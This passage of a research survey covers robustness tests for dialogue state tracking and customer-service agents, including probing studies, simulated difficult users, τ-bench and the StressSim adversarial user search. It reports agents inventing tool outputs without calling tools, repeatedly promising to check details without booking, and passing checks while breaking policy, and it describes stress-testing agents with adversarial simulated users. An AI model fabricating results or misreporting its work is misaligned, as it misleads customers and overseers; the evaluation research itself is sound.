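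Readouts of the model's internal state at the last position before it writes its query identified the active domain with an F1 of 93 to 98 and the active slots with an F1 of 75 to 81. That state therefore contains a fairly good record of which domain and slots are active.

The values themselves are much harder to find at the point of action. Dokme and Heck examined 3,255 cases in which a value had come up exactly three turns earlier. A readout identified the value 96% to 99% of the time at the words where it appeared, but only 18% to 31% of the time at the point of action.

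The high figure is unsurprising, since that readout is taken at the position of the word itself. A further test suggests that the low figure does not mean the model forgot the value. When the researchers supplied the start of the query up to the slot's name, such as "domain: restaurant; area:", a readout at that point recovered the value 62% to 94% of the time. The model seems to retrieve the value when it starts to fill in the slot. Names, times and booking numbers were an exception. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, readouts recovered them only 3% to 36% of the time, even with the slot's name in place.

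To check that the models use the original words, Dokme and Heck blocked all later positions from drawing on them. This reduced how often the models chose the right value from 47–61% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### A change of mind in three steps

Suppose a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the centre, then says "On second thought, make it expensive instead" and confirms the change. The correct query is now "domain: restaurant; area: centre; pricerange: expensive". Dokme and Heck describe the required process as append, select and deploy.

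When a user changes a request from "cheap" to "expensive", the correction adds the new word to the conversation without removing the old one. These models process text from left to right, so later text can't change how they represent an earlier word. In 304 changes of mind from SGD, readouts at the two mentions identified the old value 87% to 90% of the time and the new one 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

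In the selection step, the model has to settle on "expensive". A readout at the point of action picked the current value only 51% to 59% of the time on paired MultiWOZ dialogues, which differ only in a final cue. The models often did better, and the largest Llama chose correctly in 84% of those dialogues, so the readout misses something the model can compute. The small Qwen model did much worse. It was right in exactly one of the two dialogues in about 81% of pairs, as it would be if it ignored the cue.

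In the deploy step, the model has to include the price range in its query. A model that writes only "domain: restaurant; area: centre" fails this step, even if it would have written "expensive" after "pricerange:".

The old value keeps some influence after the user withdraws it. Dokme and Heck hid the only mention of the first value from the rest of the computation and measured how the odds of that value against the new one changed. The odds fell more than two-million-fold on average when the user had kept the first value, and about 550-fold when the user had replaced it. The 550-fold fall is weak evidence on its own, because hiding the only mention of a word will nearly always make the word less likely. The comparison shows that the models relied on the old mention less after the change, but didn't ignore it.

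Mistakes in simulated conversations are a better guide to the practical effect. When simulated users changed their minds, the small Qwen model searched for the old value instead of the new one in 29 of 753 cases (4%), and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 121 of 884 (14%). Hiding the old mention corrected 17 of Qwen's 29 errors and 47 of Llama's 121, while hiding unrelated text corrected at most 11%, so the old mention caused many of these errors. Still, even small models usually handled a clear change of mind. The simulated users announced their changes in stock phrases, so real customers may be harder to follow.

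Newer models also have trouble when requests develop over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned single questions into seven-turn conversations in which the user adds details twice, revises details twice and switches tasks twice. Each conversation ends with the original question, so the original answer key still applies. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research and from 86% to 80% on programming.

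All nine models that Tack and colleagues tested lost between 16% and 23% of their accuracy on the mathematics problems. These scores mix revisions with added details and new tasks, so they don't show how often a model used a withdrawn value, but they make it unlikely that the difficulty is limited to small or old models. The difficulty also extends beyond LAUG's scripted self-corrections, which give the wrong and right values side by side in one message.

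### Details that never reach the query

Old values explain only a small part of the errors. A model may also leave a requirement out of its query. Dokme and Heck sorted these omissions by whether a readout found the slot active and whether the model, if given the slot's name, preferred the right value. The table pools 2,876 omissions from seven models. The third column shows how often the small Qwen model filled in the right value after the researchers added the slot's name to its query. The last column concerns a corrective program described below.

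| What the measurements found | Share of omissions | Fixed by adding the slot's name (Qwen 7B) | Fixed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| slot not active | 35% | 48% | 0% |
| slot active, wrong value preferred | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| slot active, right value available | 24% | 93% | 83% |
| unclear | 34% | 55% | under 1% |

In about a quarter of the omissions, the model had what it needed but didn't use it. A one-word reminder, the slot's name, fixed 93% of these cases in Qwen and 49% in the small Llama model. The 93% is partly a result of how the cases were selected, since the researchers had also used the slot's name to decide which ones to include.

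### Why better queries rarely rescued the booking

Dokme and Heck used these findings to build a controller that edits the model's query before it reaches the database. If the readout gives a missing slot a probability above 70%, the controller looks for the latest value in the user's messages and adds it. If the readout gives a slot in the query a probability below 50%, the controller deletes that slot unless the user explicitly asked for it. The method needs labelled training dialogues and access to the model's internals, so it won't work on a model available only through a vendor's service.

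They tested it with five models on 1,000 simulated users each:

| System | Exact queries | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% |
| Model with controller | 62.1% | 37.1% |
| Separate small tracker writes the query | 54.9% | 37.2% |
| Correct query supplied | 98.3% | 42.3% |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exact queries, but task success rose by only 9.9 points. Even with almost perfect queries (last row), success reached only 42.3%, so better queries could add at most about 15 points in this setup, and the controller achieved roughly two thirds of that.

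The remaining failures came from other parts of the conversation. After a correct search, the model still has to describe the right place and give the information the user requested. With correct queries, the small Llama model succeeded with 22% of users and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model with 69%. Both used the same database and simulated users, so differences in the quality of their replies probably explain much of the gap.

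Many of the corrected queries may not have mattered much, because an inexact query can return the same restaurants as the correct one. Success also requires a whole conversation to go well, whereas exact-query accuracy scores each search separately.

Simple cleanup accounts for some of the controller's gain. The models often wrote values that the database doesn't allow, such as "area: Cambridge", when the permitted areas are parts of the city. Removing only these values would have raised the share of exact queries to 44.5%, a gain about 42% as large as the controller's.

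The third row of the table shows the older design, a separate tracker that writes out the full state before each search. With only 60 million parameters, the tracker led to as many successful conversations as the controller. However, it introduced errors into about 35% of the queries that the model had already got right, compared with under 4% for the controller. For models of this size, doing without an explicit state brought no clear advantage in task success.

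Dokme and Heck also varied the users' language. The simulated users speak in fixed templates, and when GPT-4o mini reworded every message, the models' exact-query rate fell only from 31.8% to 28.7%. On 4,490 turns from MultiWOZ's human-written dialogues, the rate was 16.8% for the models alone and 32.6% with the controller.

The contrast resembles the one in LAUG, where real speakers lowered performance far more than generated paraphrases did. But the models' trouble with human wording may explain only part of the contrast. The human dialogues have MultiWOZ's noisy labels. Their reference states also include details that the user merely accepted from the system, such as the name of a recommended hotel, even though the prompt told the models to use "only what the user has told you".

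### A second person joins the conversation

Each MultiWOZ dialogue has only one user, a tourist, although people often plan a meal or a trip together. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* adds a friend of the tourist to the MultiWOZ 2.1 test set. GPT-4o wrote the friend's remarks and inserted them after the tourist's messages. They average ten words and appear in 84% of turns. GPT-4o had instructions not to add or change any requirement, and it then checked each remark against the correct state, so the correct answers stay the same.

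Five language models tracked the dialogue state with and without the friend. Each score is an average over five domains scored separately, so it is higher than ordinary joint goal accuracy (JGA) would be.

| Model | JGA, tourist alone | Points lost with a friend | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 3.3 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 3.5 | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 1.4 | 3% |
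| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3% | 2.3 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 1.1 | 4% |

The paper calls the drops substantial and stresses that GPT-4o and Claude lost the most. Those two models also started with the highest scores, and Gemini lost a slightly larger share of its original score. A loss of 3% to 7% is modest compared with the losses that new names or speech caused for trackers in other experiments.

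Faulty remarks don't seem to cause the lower scores. Three reviewers read 100 of the dialogues and found that, by a strict standard, the friend left the requirements unchanged in 94.5% of cases. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on 100 dialogues without this problem.

In one clear error, the model fails to record the hotel's name after the tourist asks about Warkworth House and the friend is curious about its history. In a second error, the tourist wants Mediterranean food and the friend suggests exploring options "in the center together". The model wrongly records that the area doesn't matter, but a human clerk might well have written down "centre". A friend's wishes count in a real group, so a test that requires the model to ignore them is a little artificial.

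The experiment also has no control in which the tourist makes the extra remark, so it is hard to tell whether the second speaker caused the models' errors or any additional chat would have caused them. The friends never disagree or negotiate with each other, and dialogues in which they did would probably be harder to follow.

GPT-4o's reported drop in accuracy on values copied from the user's words, from 90.6% to 50.0%, looks wrong. If it had missed half of those values, its JGA could hardly have fallen by only 3.5 points. The JGA figure is more believable because it nearly matches the result on the 100 checked dialogues.

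### Words replaced at random

*Interpretable and Robust Dialogue State Tracking via Natural Language Summarization with LLMs* (2025) describes NL-DST, a language model fine-tuned to write the state as a sentence, such as "User is looking for a train from London Kings Cross to Cambridge". To test robustness, the researchers replaced 10% or 20% of the words in each MultiWOZ 2.1 user message with random tokens.

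| Tracker | JGA, clean | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | Share lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-DST | 65.9% | 60.3% | 52.1% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | 58.1% | 51.2% | 43.5% | 25% |
| BERT | 52.7% | 45.1% | 36.8% | 30% |
| Hand-written rules | 35.2% | 28.5% | 21.3% | 39% |

NL-DST kept the largest share of its accuracy, but all four trackers lost a similar number of percentage points at 20% noise, between 13.8 and 15.9. The paper attributes NL-DST's robustness to its sentence format. However, the researchers tested a version of the same language model that wrote ordinary slots and values only on clean messages, not on noisy ones, so the advantage may come from a better underlying model.

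The test is a poor imitation of real users. Typing errors usually leave most of a word's letters in place, and misheard words tend to sound like the original, but a random token preserves neither the spelling nor the sound. If a random token replaces "cheap", nobody could recover the price range, so the input is no longer valid.

The paper doesn't say whether the noise could affect slot values, but the scores suggest that it often left them recoverable. If a user gives six one-word values once each, 20% noise leaves all six intact only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). NL-DST nevertheless kept 79% of its accuracy, and even the hand-written rules kept 61%. Either the noise left many of the values intact or the system's replies repeated them. The paper also doesn't explain how free-text sentences were converted into slots for JGA, and a lenient conversion could have raised NL-DST's scores. These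 results are therefore very weak evidence about how language models handle messy input from customers.

### Did the models see MultiWOZ in training?

MultiWOZ has been public since 2018, so a language model's training data may include the dialogues and perhaps the correct answers. This contamination would raise the model's scores on clean inputs without making it better at understanding users. The risk is well known for models trained directly on the dataset. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports that these models easily memorise the dialogues instead of learning to generalise.

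For general models, the most direct evidence comes from *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (King and Flanigan, 2024). King and Flanigan searched all the training data of StarCoder, a model trained mainly on computer code, for labelled dialogue turns. They found 42 turns with dialogue-state labels, 19 of which matched MultiWOZ word for word, but no complete labelled dialogue. Some of the turns came from online discussions of faults in dialogue software. The 42 turns are equivalent to less than 0.06% of the 71,522 labelled turns in MultiWOZ.

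To estimate the effect, King and Flanigan put the fragments they had found into StarCoder's prompt. Task success went from 15% to 14%, so the fragments didn't seem to help the model recall memorized data. This test doesn't measure what the model learned from the fragments in training, which would require retraining it without them. The search also covered only labelled turns, and a model could still learn the names of Cambridge's hotels and the way MultiWOZ's tourists talk from unlabelled dialogues.

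StarCoder's training data may not be typical either, because models trained on more of the web could have seen much more of MultiWOZ. GPT-4o's clean score was 19 points higher on the corrected labels of version 2.4 than on the original labels of version 2.0. A model that mostly reproduced memorised labels from version 2.0 would have scored higher on that version. This is some indirect evidence against large-scale memorisation, but memorisation could still have added a few points to the score.

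Even a few points gained from memory would matter for robustness tests, because a model can recall a familiar message more easily than a reworded one. Suppose a model understands 60% of turns and gets another 5% right from memory. If rewording lowers understanding to 55% and prevents recall entirely, the score falls by ten points, but only five of them reflect lost understanding. New, unpublished dialogues would avoid the problem. King and Flanigan knew of no available language model that anyone could verify as uncontaminated for this task.

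## Simulated users who digress, lose patience or ask for the impossible

Recorded conversations are good enough for testing a tracker, which only reads the messages. They don't work for testing an agent that writes its own replies, because the user's next message should depend on the agent's reply.

*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks for Indian food. In the recording, the clerk asks about the price range and the user answers, "Expensive would be great." If the system under test asks about the area instead, which is just as sensible, the recorded user still gives the answer about price, and the system has to continue a conversation that no longer makes sense.

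Cheng and colleagues replaced the recorded dialogues with a user simulator that writes each message in response to the system's last reply. One system's success rate on MultiWOZ rose from 85.4% with the recorded dialogues to 91.0% with the simulator, perhaps partly because the simulated user was easy to serve. When the researchers trained a system and the simulator together, success reached nearly 98%, but programs trained together can also adapt to each other's response patterns.

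### How τ-bench scores a live conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that works for an online shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change the company's database. A language model plays the customer from an instruction that the agent can't see. A live conversation has no reference replies to compare with, so *τ-bench* checks the database at the end.

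One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction is specific enough that only one final database state is correct. The agent passes if it leaves the database in that state and its messages contain the two amounts, regardless of how it conducts the conversation.

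τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Its check is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Later audits also found faults in the tasks and the scoring, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes. A successor, τ²-bench, adds technical-support tasks in which the customer can operate tools too, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

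### Four kinds of difficult user

The customers in τ-bench generally cooperate. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for customers who sincerely want the task done but are hard to serve. They took its four behaviours from marketing research and from logs of real conversations with language models.

| Behaviour | Example | How the simulator produces it |
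|---|---|---|
| Unavailable service | "Book me a window seat on the train", when the booking tool has no seat option | adds three impossible wishes to the user's goal |
| Digression | asks for sightseeing advice while booking a train | adds remarks that suit a randomly chosen persona, and complains if the agent ignores them |
| Impatience | "Stop wasting my time and just get it done!" | adds insults, threats or urging after a failure or delay, with growing probability |
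| Incomplete utterance | "Book train, 2" or "I want to res" | shortens a message drastically or cuts it off |

A simulated user who is complaining might leave out the day of travel, and the agent would then fail because of the simulator's error. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues split each goal into pieces of information, such as the day and the number of travellers. A language model ticks off each piece when the user mentions it. If the user tries to end the conversation early, the program adds the missing pieces to the message. If the program has cut a message short, it keeps the lost details on the list so that the user sends them again. A second module stops the user from ending the conversation just after telling the agent to make a booking.

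Another model then checked each finished conversation for goal alignment, meaning that the user had told the agent everything it needed to know. The researchers reran any that failed. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, only 37 failed, and the checker was wrong about roughly half of those. The agents therefore nearly always received the necessary information at some point, though not always in a convenient form.

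Shim and colleagues also turned MultiWOZ into a live environment. They wrote 11 tools around its database for searching, booking, cancelling and looking up how the other tools work. They chose 89 scenarios that require bookings in more than one domain and counted a conversation as successful only if the final bookings matched the reference exactly.

The researchers used 157 tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the eight in which the agent should transfer the customer to a person. They also removed the transfer tool because agents overused it. In an earlier trial with 240 conversations for each kind of user, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative users, 58 who asked for unavailable services and 87 impatient ones. Removing the tool makes it easier to measure whether an agent can finish the job, but a company might well want an angry customer to reach a person.

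### What happened to the success rates

Shim and colleagues ran every scenario four times with each kind of user. These are the success rates on MultiWOZ:

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
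| Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 14.7% |

GPT-4.1-mini's four scores fell by between 2.0 and 4.5 points. Each score comes from 356 conversations, so chance alone could produce a difference of about four points between two scores near 90%. But all four fell, and they fell by similar amounts when the researchers added 143 simpler scenarios, so the effect is probably real but small.

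The 20.5-point drop for Qwen3-235B with digressing users is too large to be due to chance. Digression was the most damaging behaviour overall, reducing the number of successes by an average of 29% across the five agents and both benchmarks. On τ-bench, it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score from 45.5% to 39.5%, while impatience and incomplete messages had almost no effect on that agent.

GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ fell much further when simulated users combined two behaviours. With users who both digressed and sent incomplete messages, it fell by 16.6 points to 76.1%, while the two separate losses add up to only about 8 points. Shim and colleagues consider this pairing less natural than most, since people send fragments when they type and tend to ramble when they talk. However, the rate fell almost as far, to 78.1%, when users combined incomplete messages with requests for unavailable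 services, a pairing the researchers do consider natural.

### Repeated look-ups, invented results and apologies

In the MultiWOZ environment, an agent has to look up a tool's documentation before it can use the tool properly. When users asked for unavailable services, some agents kept reopening documentation they had already read, apparently searching for a way to help. GPT-4.1-mini's repeated look-ups rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per conversation, and Llama's from 1.29 to 1.91.

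Qwen3-235B rarely did this. It more often made up a tool's output without calling the tool. This happened 0.33 times per conversation with cooperative users, 1.13 times with users who wanted unavailable services and 1.01 times with users who digressed.

In one of the printed conversations, a user wants a table for seven, a private dining room and Beef Wellington ordered in advance. The agent promises more than a dozen times to check or confirm the details, usually asking the user to hold on, but never reports a booking. The database check catches this failure because the booking is missing. It would not catch an agent that booked the table but falsely promised the private room.

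Incomplete messages led agents to call tools with made-up parameter names more often. Qwen3-30B did this 4.8 times per conversation with cooperative users and 6.4 times with incomplete messages. The error was rare on τ-bench, where the agent's instructions already contain all the documentation. Four of the five agents also lost a smaller share of their successes to incomplete messages on τ-bench than on MultiWOZ, so part of the drop on MultiWOZ probably comes from how the environment supplies its documentation.

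Agents more often failed to make any booking when users digressed. Qwen3-235B failed to make a required booking 59 times with cooperative users and 189 times with digressing ones. But some of the simulated users' complaints are unfair. One user asks about the highest score in golf history, and the agent answers that it has no access to golf records. The user then complains that the question "went completely unanswered". A complaint can also replace the user's next message about the booking, which uses up a turn without giving the agent any useful information.

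Impatient users received many more apologies. On MultiWOZ, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's messages with an apology rose from 1% to 14%. Shim and colleagues argue that apologising delays the task, annoys the user further and uses up the limited number of steps, but their figures offer little support for this. GPT-4.1-nano apologised the most, in 36% of its messages to impatient users, yet its success rate didn't fall, while Qwen3-235B apologised the least, in 12%, and its success rate fell by 8.4 points. An apology also uses no extra step if the same message moves the booking forward.

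### How much of the loss comes from the step limit

Each agent had 30 steps per conversation, and a step was either one tool call or one message to the user. An agent that ran out of steps failed, even if it was close to finishing. For each agent, the table shows how much success on MultiWOZ fell when users digressed, alongside the increase in conversations that failed because the agent ran out of steps.

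| Agent | Success lost, points | Increase in failures at the limit, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.2 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.1 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13.8 | 29 |

The increase can exceed the loss because some of those conversations would have failed anyway. The limit explains only about a fifth of the loss for Qwen3-235B, but it could explain most or all of it for the three weakest agents.

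Shim and colleagues reran the two weakest agents with 50 steps. For Qwen3-30B, the gap between cooperative and difficult users shrank by more than a third, from 21.1 to 13.2 points with digressing users and from 22.2 to 13.5 with incomplete messages. Shim and colleagues understate this change when they conclude that the gap stayed at a comparable level. The rerun also shows how noisy the scores are, since GPT-4.1-nano's success rate with impatient users fell from 26.7% to 19.4% when it had more steps.

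Some limit on conversation length is reasonable because real customers don't wait forever, but a simulated user can keep going long after a person would have given up. In one airline conversation, the simulated customer demands a refund that the agent says its policy forbids. The customer threatens, pleads and starts again, and the agent politely refuses at least 20 times. The printed conversation ends without the customer leaving, so it may have reached the limit. If so, the agent failed the task even though refusing was apparently correct.

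### Polite replies and broken procedures

Shi, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE: A Service Agent Graph-guided Evaluation Benchmark*, tested 27 models in six customer-service settings, including airline refunds and lost parcels. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the SAGE that Khoury and colleagues built to check recorded states.) The benchmark turns a company's written procedure into a flow chart. At each turn, the agent must classify the situation, such as the customer's mood or the type of order, and choose the action that the chart requires. Three language models determine the correct classification, and a program derives the correct action from it. The same three models rate the quality of the reply.

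As the simulated users became more hostile, the agents followed the procedure less well and broke the required output format more often, but the ratings of their replies hardly changed. A company that judged its agent by how it sounds could miss the decline. The experiment doesn't isolate hostility, however, because the most hostile users also brought harder problems, such as safety emergencies. Shim and colleagues control for this better by leaving the task unchanged.

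Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025), in *ChatChecker*, had GPT-4o play either ordinary users or challenging ones. The challenging users talked to a MultiWOZ agent that ran on GPT-4 Turbo and to an assistant that helps people set goals. Another program looked for breakdowns, meaning replies after which a conversation becomes hard to continue. These are averages for ten conversations:

| System and users | Conversations with a breakdown | Breakdowns | Crashes |
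|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ agent, ordinary users | 6.8 | 22.6 | 1.6 |
| MultiWOZ agent, challenging users | 9.2 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| Goal-setting assistant, ordinary users | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Goal-setting assistant, challenging users | 6.6 | 30.8 | 0 |

The MultiWOZ agent had more breakdowns in total with challenging users, but those conversations were also longer. Its rate per reply barely changed, from about 0.25 breakdowns with ordinary users to 0.23 with challenging ones. The goal-setting assistant's rate rose from 0.03 to 0.13. These figures are rough because the breakdown detector misclassified about a third of the English replies in a separate test set.

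Crashes are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the detector. The MultiWOZ agent crashed when GPT-4 Turbo wrote output in an invalid format. Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of error became more common with hostile users. Even when counted per reply, crashes were about twice as frequent with challenging users. *ChatChecker* states in its text that more than two thirds of the conversations with challenging users crashed, but its results give an average of four in ten.

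*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user an emotion, such as anxiety or frustration, and counts the conversation as a failure if the user gives up before the agent has finished. The benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains. The best agent, GLM-5.3, completed 78.6% of them on average and 66.5% in all three runs.

Those scores came from tests with GLM-5.2 as the user. When Qwen3-235B played the user, the best agent completed only 55.9% of tasks, so an agent's score depends heavily on which model plays the user. The tasks also need about twice as many tool calls as those in τ-bench, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from emotion.

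None of these simulators searches for the user most likely to make an agent fail. A difficult simulated user also may not resemble a difficult real one. Nine annotators judged Shim and colleagues' simulated users more realistic than those of a simpler simulator about 70% of the time, but that only compares one simulator with another. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests.

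### Training on difficult users

Companies often train a small model on a larger model's successful conversations because the small model costs less to run. Shim and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,308 MultiWOZ conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini had succeeded. They then repeated the training with the same number of conversations but changed the mix of users to 40% cooperative and 15% for each difficult behaviour.

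| Users in the test | Trained on cooperative users | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Unavailable service | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digression | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Incomplete | 73.0% | 78.4% |

The model trained only on cooperative users seemed almost as good as GPT-4.1-mini until a user asked for something unavailable. It had learned to make bookings but had seen few examples of declining a request and continuing the conversation. When users made impossible requests, its repeated look-ups rose from 0.07 to 1.86 per conversation. Training on the mixture fixed most of this without lowering the score for cooperative users. Doubling the share of users who send incomplete messages further raised the score with those users, to 82.3%, but slightly lowered the scores with cooperative, digressing and impatient users.

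The same simulator produced both the training users and the test users, so these gains may overstate how well the model would handle other users. LAUG had the same problem, since training on its altered messages recovered much more of the lost performance on synthetic tests than on real speech.

Singh and colleagues found some evidence of wider benefits when they trained small Qwen models on conversations in which the agent succeeded before an emotional user lost patience. This filter removes conversations in which the agent keeps asking the customer for details it could look up itself. Training on all ten domains raised average success by 17 to 25 points. A version trained on only four domains also improved on the other six, and the gains carried over to τ-bench, which has different tasks and a different simulator. Much of the improvement could still come from extra practice with tools rather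 than with difficult users.

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. The researchers gave each sentence in a cooperative user's messages up to a 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]", and the user didn't know what the agent had missed. They tested small agents on the shop tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

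A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with clear users completed 85.5% of the ToolWOZ tasks when the test users were clear and 74.6% when 40% of their sentences were masked. Training with equally masked users barely changed the latter score, to 74.8%. On τ²-bench, training with masked users lowered the score on masked conversations from 41.2% to 39.2%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The difference in training may explain much of the contrast with Shim and colleagues. Their small model copied a stronger model's successful handling of difficult users, while the agents in Bao and colleagues had to discover good responses for themselves. The difficulties also differ, because the simulator in the earlier experiment made sure that every necessary detail arrived, whereas masking can remove a detail permanently unless the agent asks again. An instruction warning the agent about incomplete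 messages made it ask five times as often after a masked message, but changed its success rate by less than two points.

Changing how the agent learns from its attempts did help. Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question counts no more than a repeated failed search. Bao and colleagues had the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then compares turns from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation. The notes serve much the same purpose as an explicit dialogue state.

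With masked users on ToolWOZ, this method raised the 2-billion-parameter agent's score from 72.0% to 76.8% and the 4-billion-parameter agent's from 74.8% to 81.5%. Three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the smaller gain, taken alone, could be chance. However, both agents scored higher with the new method at every level of masking, including none. Part of its lead may come from a short round of training on 33 example conversations, which the agents in the ordinary comparison didn't receive.

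## The StressSim experiment: the hardest user who still wants the same thing

In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio use StressSim to search over whole conversations for the user behaviour that makes an agent fail most often at a given task. The simulated user must keep the same goal and act like a plausible customer. Shim and colleagues had scripted their difficult users' habits by hand, and PromptAttack searched for damaging wordings one message at a time.

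### How the search works

The simulated user has three modules, all running on GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model. A tracker splits the user's goal into parts, such as booking a restaurant and booking a train, and records progress on each. A planner uses that record and the conversation to choose the user's next move: what to reveal or ask, what tone to use, whether to make a mistake and whether to stop. A writer turns the plan into a message without access to the rest of the conversation.

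Only the planner's instructions change during the search. For each task, a language model writes several versions of the instructions, and each version is tested in one conversation with the agent. The search keeps the versions that hurt the agent's performance most, and the language model revises them after reading those conversations. The search runs for four rounds and uses 20 conversations per task. The instructions can contain tactics, such as holding back a detail until the agent asks for it, but not the facts of the task. The search doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

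Each conversation τ gets the score

$$R(\tau) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j(\tau) - \beta\,\big(1 - C(\tau)\big)$$

Here m is the number of parts in the task, S_j is 1 if the agent completed part j and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the conversation was valid and 0 otherwise. The search tries to maximize R. A valid conversation scores −0.5 if the agent books the restaurant but not the train, and 0, the highest possible score, if it books neither. The penalty β is 5, so an invalid conversation scores between −6 and −5, below every valid one.

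A conversation is valid only if the user states or confirms every detail the agent needs, without waiting for the agent to supply it first. The user must also sound natural, avoid contradictions and excessive repetition, let the task move forward and genuinely pursue the goal. Language models judge all of these conditions.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two scores describe how an agent does over repeated runs of the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates for that task are

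$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The expression with c above k counts the ways to choose k runs from c. If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, its pass@1 is 0.8. Any four of the five runs include a success, so its pass@4 is 1. Only one of the five ways to choose four runs leaves out the failure, so its pass^4 is 0.2. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

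Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. They argue that pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one attempt that works, but that a customer-service agent has to be reliable. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of their shop tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all eight runs. With the same 61% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 2% in all eight (0.61⁸), so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

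With five runs per task, a single failure on an otherwise perfect task lowers its pass^4 score by 0.8 but its pass@1 score by only 0.2. A task scores 1 on pass^4 if solved in all five runs, 0.2 if solved in four, and 0 if solved in fewer.

### What happened to the scores

Sharma and colleagues took 50 tasks each from MultiWOZ and from τ-bench's shop and airline domains. They discarded invalid conversations and retried, up to 15 times, until they had five valid ones per task. The standard user in the table is a language model given only the original goal.

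| Tasks | Agent | pass@1, standard | pass@1, StressSim | pass^4, standard | pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.532 | 0.168 |
| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 0.924 | 0.784 | 0.820 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.940 | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.620 |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.268 | 0.240 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Shop | Kimi K2.6 | 0.552 | 0.272 | 0.320 | 0.000 |
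| Shop | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.588 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| Shop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | 0.332 | 0.296 | 0.112 |
| Airline | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Airline | Kimi K2.6 | 0.408 | 0.348 | 0.200 | 0.072 |
| Airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.380 | 0.288 | 0.244 | 0.076 |

StressSim reportedly reduced task completion by an average of 70%. That figure fits the pass^4 results if we exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears only in a later test, and the airline row that was already at zero. On the same three benchmarks and three agents, pass@1 fell by an average of 19%. Most of the gap arises because pass^4 requires four successes in a row. If an agent's chance of success fell by 19% on every task, its chance of succeeding four times in a row would fall by 57%, since 0.81⁴ is about 0.43.

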